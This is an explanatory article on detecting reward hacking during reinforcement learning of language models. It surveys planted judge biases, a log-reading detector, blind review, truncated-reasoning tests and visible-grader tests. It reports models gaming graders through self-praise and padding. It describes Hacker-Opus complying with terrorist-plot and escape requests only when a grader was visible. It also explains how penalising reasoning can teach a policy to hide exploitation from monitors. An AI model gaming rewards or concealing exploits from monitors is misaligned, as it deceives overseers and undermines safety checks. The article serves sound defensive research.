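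Hacking generally started earlier when the odds ratio was higher, probably because training reinforces a feature that often appears in good answers, and the feature then receives its bonus more often. If the feature mostly appears in bad answers, their lower rubric scores discourage it. The pattern also held when the researchers changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0. But it rests on very few biases, and the comparison leaves out the two that never led to hacking. A low odds ratio also doesn't prevent hacking in a long run, since the policy eventually learned self-praise on both datasets.

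A bias is more *exploitable* if the policy's use of the feature grows faster after the onset. In five of the six runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40% in the next 100 steps. The exception was the format bias, where the feature took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, whatever the size of the bonus. When asked directly to produce each feature, Qwen3-4B managed the required format only 66% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for the others. A stronger policy might therefore exploit a complicated feature faster than a weaker policy would.

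The planted self-praise bias lowered performance on IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark. The starting model scored 31.7 and a policy trained without a planted bias scored 33.3, but the policy trained on VerInstruct with the self-praise bias scored 23.7. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark where an LLM judge compares answers, the same three models scored 10.3, 8.5 and 10.5, so a developer who relied on it would have preferred the policy that had learned to praise itself.

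### A detector that reads the training log

Wang's team also built an LLM agent that searches a training log for the onset. The agent sees the training step, prompt, answer, rubric and total score, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, proposes a feature that may be earning extra reward, counts how often that feature appears at different steps, and narrows down when it began to spread.

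The table compares this agent with three alternatives. Errors are totals over the runs in which each detector found hacking, and costs are averages over four runs.

| Detector | Hacking found | Total error in steps | Steps outside the intervals | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 120 | 11 | $0.05 |
| Claude Code (a general coding agent) with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 198 | 80 | $0.06 |
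| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 6 of 6 | 274 | 224 | $1.56 |
| Qwen3.5-plus reading reasoning and answers at 16 fixed steps | 3 of 6 | 217 | 172 | under $0.01 |

The specialised agent was off by 20 steps on average, and most of its total error came from the format run, where its estimate still fell within the interval. It beat the general coding agent with the same language model, so its search method explains part of its success. A gradual change in style is hard to see in one step's answers. The detector that read a few samples at fixed steps missed half the cases, and giving it the scores as well did not help.

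The agent found all six cases, but every run in the comparison contained hacking, so the result doesn't show how often it would raise a false alarm. It also had the complete log, so it located the start of hacking only after the run had ended. A developer could run it repeatedly on a growing log to catch hacking earlier, but the researchers did not report such a test.

The agent was better at finding when the problem began than what caused it. In the tone run, its estimate was only 7 steps off, but it blamed padding with comments about the answer itself when the cause was warm closings. A developer who wants to repair the judge therefore still has to test the suggested cause. Each of these runs also had only one planted bias, while real judges have several at once.

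### Scoring answers with and without a suspect feature

A developer who suspects that a grader favours some feature can first check the training log, which requires no new grading. The log usually holds several scored answers to each prompt, so the developer can compare the average scores of answers with and without the feature. OpenAI used this kind of comparison to trace the goblins to one of its rewards.

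The result can be misleading if the feature tends to accompany good or bad answers. Suppose that, as in CHERRL, a judge adds 0.5 for self-praise, and that self-praising answers are otherwise worse by 0.2. The observed difference is then only 0.3. If self-praising answers are otherwise better by 0.2, the difference is 0.7, and a developer would overestimate the bias. This problem affects the cases that are hardest to notice, because a feature with a low odds ratio will look less rewarding than it is.

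Editing the answers to add or remove the feature, as in the audits described earlier, gives a cleaner result. Scoring 500 answers with and without the feature takes 1,000 calls to the grader. Neither comparison can find a feature nobody thought to look for, although comparing early answers with late ones can suggest candidates.

### Blind review of the highest-scoring answers

People can notice problems that no one has named in advance, but they can read only a few answers. They are more likely to find a trick that fools the grader if they read top-scoring answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers contain such a trick. If 40% of those 50 and 4% of the others get the top score, the trick appears in 20 of the 58 top answers. A random sample of 20 answers would contain one example on average, and none 36% of the time, while a sample of 20 top-scoring answers would contain about seven.

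The reviewers should not know an answer's score or training step, because they may look harder for faults if they know it came late in training. Mixing in top-scoring answers from early in training gives the reviewers a fair comparison. If the later answers have higher scores but reviewers like them no better, the grader is probably rewarding something other than quality.

The blind review by Wang and colleagues gives some evidence that people can apply such labels consistently. Five of the paper's authors labelled the planted feature as absent, emerging or dominant in 120 answers, without seeing the step or the score. The answers came from before, around and after the onset in four of the runs. All five agreed on 85 answers, and at least three agreed on each of the rest. But they knew which feature to look for, and the sample was not limited to top-scoring answers, so the result doesn't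 show that reviewers would discover an unfamiliar trick.

At two minutes per answer, this review would have taken each person four hours. Medical or legal answers need expert reviewers, who cost more. People can also favour confident or flattering answers, as graders can, so reviewers should check the facts rather than say which answer they like.

### Judging without the rubric

A developer can look for faults in the rubric by having judges compare the same answers with and without it. In Mahmoud's strong medical run, the frontier judges' preference reversed when they no longer had the rubric, and all three moved in the same direction. Such a reversal points to the rubric, because the judges and the answers are the same.

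With three judges and 500 prompts, the comparison without the rubric takes 1,500 calls, or 3,000 if the judges see each pair in both orders. That is few enough to repeat the comparison several times during training.

A judge without a rubric uses its own standard for a good answer, including any preference for length or a confident tone. Its instructions also affect its choice, as discussed for that experiment. A reversal is therefore a reason for an expert to read the answers, not proof that the rubric is bad. Agreement between the two comparisons is even weaker evidence, because the judges may miss the same faults with or without a rubric.

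### How much reasoning the reward requires

A policy that has found a shortcut may need very little reasoning to earn a high score. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by cutting off the policy's reasoning at several points, making it answer immediately and measuring how often the answer passes. The result is the area under the curve of pass rate against the share of reasoning allowed. In this invented example, both policies pass 90% of the time when they can finish their reasoning.

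| Share of reasoning allowed | Policy that solves the problem | Policy that uses a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 80% |
| 25% | 15% | 88% |
| 50% | 40% | 90% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% |
| All | 90% | 90% |
| Area under the curve | 0.44 | 0.88 |

The areas distinguish the policies when the final pass rates can't. The test can also reveal a shortcut that doesn't appear in the written reasoning, because it depends on when the policy can give a passing answer, not on what the policy writes about its method. In experiments with mathematics and code, the test detected hacking better than language models that read the reasoning.

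An easy question also takes little reasoning, so the developer should compare the policy with its starting model on the same questions. Real learning can raise the area too, if the policy comes to know the answers. The test may miss an exploit that takes long planning, such as an attack on the scoring system. It suits tasks with a short final answer that a program can check, and is harder to apply to essays, where the policy can earn reward for headings or extra paragraphs however much it reasons.

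### Making the grader visible

OpenAI uses the term *reward-seeking* for a model that represents its grader internally and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards, rather than just picking up habits that happen to score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward, without any special prompt.

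A developer can test whether a model has made the grader its target by giving it the same requests with and without a sign that a grader will score the response. If the model refuses a harmful request in an ordinary conversation but complies when the sign is present, the prospect of a score has changed its behaviour. The test requires little more than running each request twice and making the grader believable.

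In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues studied Hacker-Opus, a version of Claude that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that rewarded cheating. The checkpoint they started from never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, so they consider reward hacking a plausible cause of the later misbehaviour. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that in ordinary conversations Hacker-Opus still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, but that it did such things when the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. A safety test with no sign of a grader would therefore have missed the change.

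*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* reports a related effect in Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers compared the model's internal activity on contrasting prompts to calculate a direction associated with automated grading. Pushing the activity in that direction changed the model's rates of violent actions, falsehoods and reward hacking. This supports the idea that a belief about grading can affect behaviour. But artificially changing a model's activity may have other effects, so the test with ordinary prompts is easier to interpret.

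A visible grader can also make a model suspect that the situation is a test. To check for this, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to read the assistant's private reasoning after a user claims to be one of its graders. DeepSeek records separately whether the reasoning mentions the grader, gives the grader as a reason to comply, or expresses suspicion of a trick, and it must quote evidence for each. These labels help distinguish a model that is seeking reward from one that believes the request is harmless because it isn't real.

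A model can pass this test and still have learned a grader's artifacts. The goblins appeared in ordinary conversations, whether or not anyone was grading. Astral Codex Ten describes the blogger Nostalgebraist's theory that training on graded tasks produces "reflexes", which carry over to ordinary use, and goal-seeking behaviour, which does not. If the theory is right, a visible grader would reveal only the goal-seeking behaviour. Hacker-Opus is also an extreme case, because Anthropic chose its training environments for their faults.

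### Why a check must stay out of the reward

Any check that affects the reward becomes part of the proxy score. Suppose a developer subtracts points whenever the policy's reasoning mentions the grader. The policy can avoid the penalty by no longer exploiting the grader, or by exploiting it without mentioning it. Only the second option keeps the reward gained from the exploit, so training may remove the mentions while the exploitation continues.

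OpenAI aims not to grade its models' chains of thought (their written reasoning) during reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that some graders nevertheless saw the reasoning while OpenAI trained several recent models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which found these incidents less worrying than they might have been. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Developers who want to keep a check out of training therefore also need a way to confirm that the training code does so.

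A check has to measure different features from the reward, as well as being left out of it. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and length, and ignored whether the answer was correct. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, almost entirely because the share of responses with a readable answer fell from 90% to 11%.

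The researchers also logged a "Confidence Theater Score", meant to measure how much a response looked like legal writing. The score never affected training, but it used the same three features as the reward and depended almost entirely on length. As the policy wrote longer responses to earn more reward, the score rose from 0.84 to 0.98. By the end it was near its maximum for almost every response, right or wrong, so it could no longer distinguish good responses from bad ones.

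A 256-token limit complicates the result. The reward kept increasing with length past that limit, and the instructions put the answer last, so the limit may have cut off many answers. Sahoo and Shenk say that testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle this. Either way, the diagnostic failed, because the score saturated.

Their other checks show that independence isn't sufficient either. One tested whether a citation looked structurally valid, and all 12 case names extracted from the trained model's responses on a smaller test set passed. But a structural test can't establish whether a case exists or is relevant. Another check compared the growth of the proxy score with the growth in correct answers. This is a sound idea, but it needs a trustworthy starting point, and the check assumed that the two rose together during the first tenth of training, when measured accuracy was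 already falling from 50% to 33%.

Choosing a checkpoint by its score on a check also optimises against that check, though far less than training against it for hundreds of steps. A developer who compares 30 checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest reference score is doing a small version of best-of-n, and may pick one that the reference judge overrates. A final test should therefore use questions and a judge that were not used to choose the checkpoint.

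The table sets the checks against the failures they can and can't catch.

| Check | Can catch | Can't reliably catch |
|---|---|---|
| Training and reference scores over time | Exploiting errors that only the training grader makes | Errors both judges share; faults in a rubric both use |
| Self-internalisation gap | The point where a policy stops getting better at meeting the rubric | A bad or incomplete rubric |
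| Agent that reads the training log | Visible habits that spread during training | Subtle errors of fact; habits present from the start |
| Scores with and without a feature | A known artifact, such as a reward for headings | Features nobody thought to test |
| Blind review of top-scoring answers | Unexpected tricks and useless answers | Rare tricks; errors that also convince the reviewers |
| Judging without the rubric | A rubric that omits or underweights something important | Faults the judges overlook with or without a rubric |
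| Reward after shortened reasoning | Shortcuts that need little reasoning | Exploits that take long planning; padding in essays |
| Visible and hidden grader | Behaviour that depends on expecting a score | Habits that appear whether or not a grader is present |
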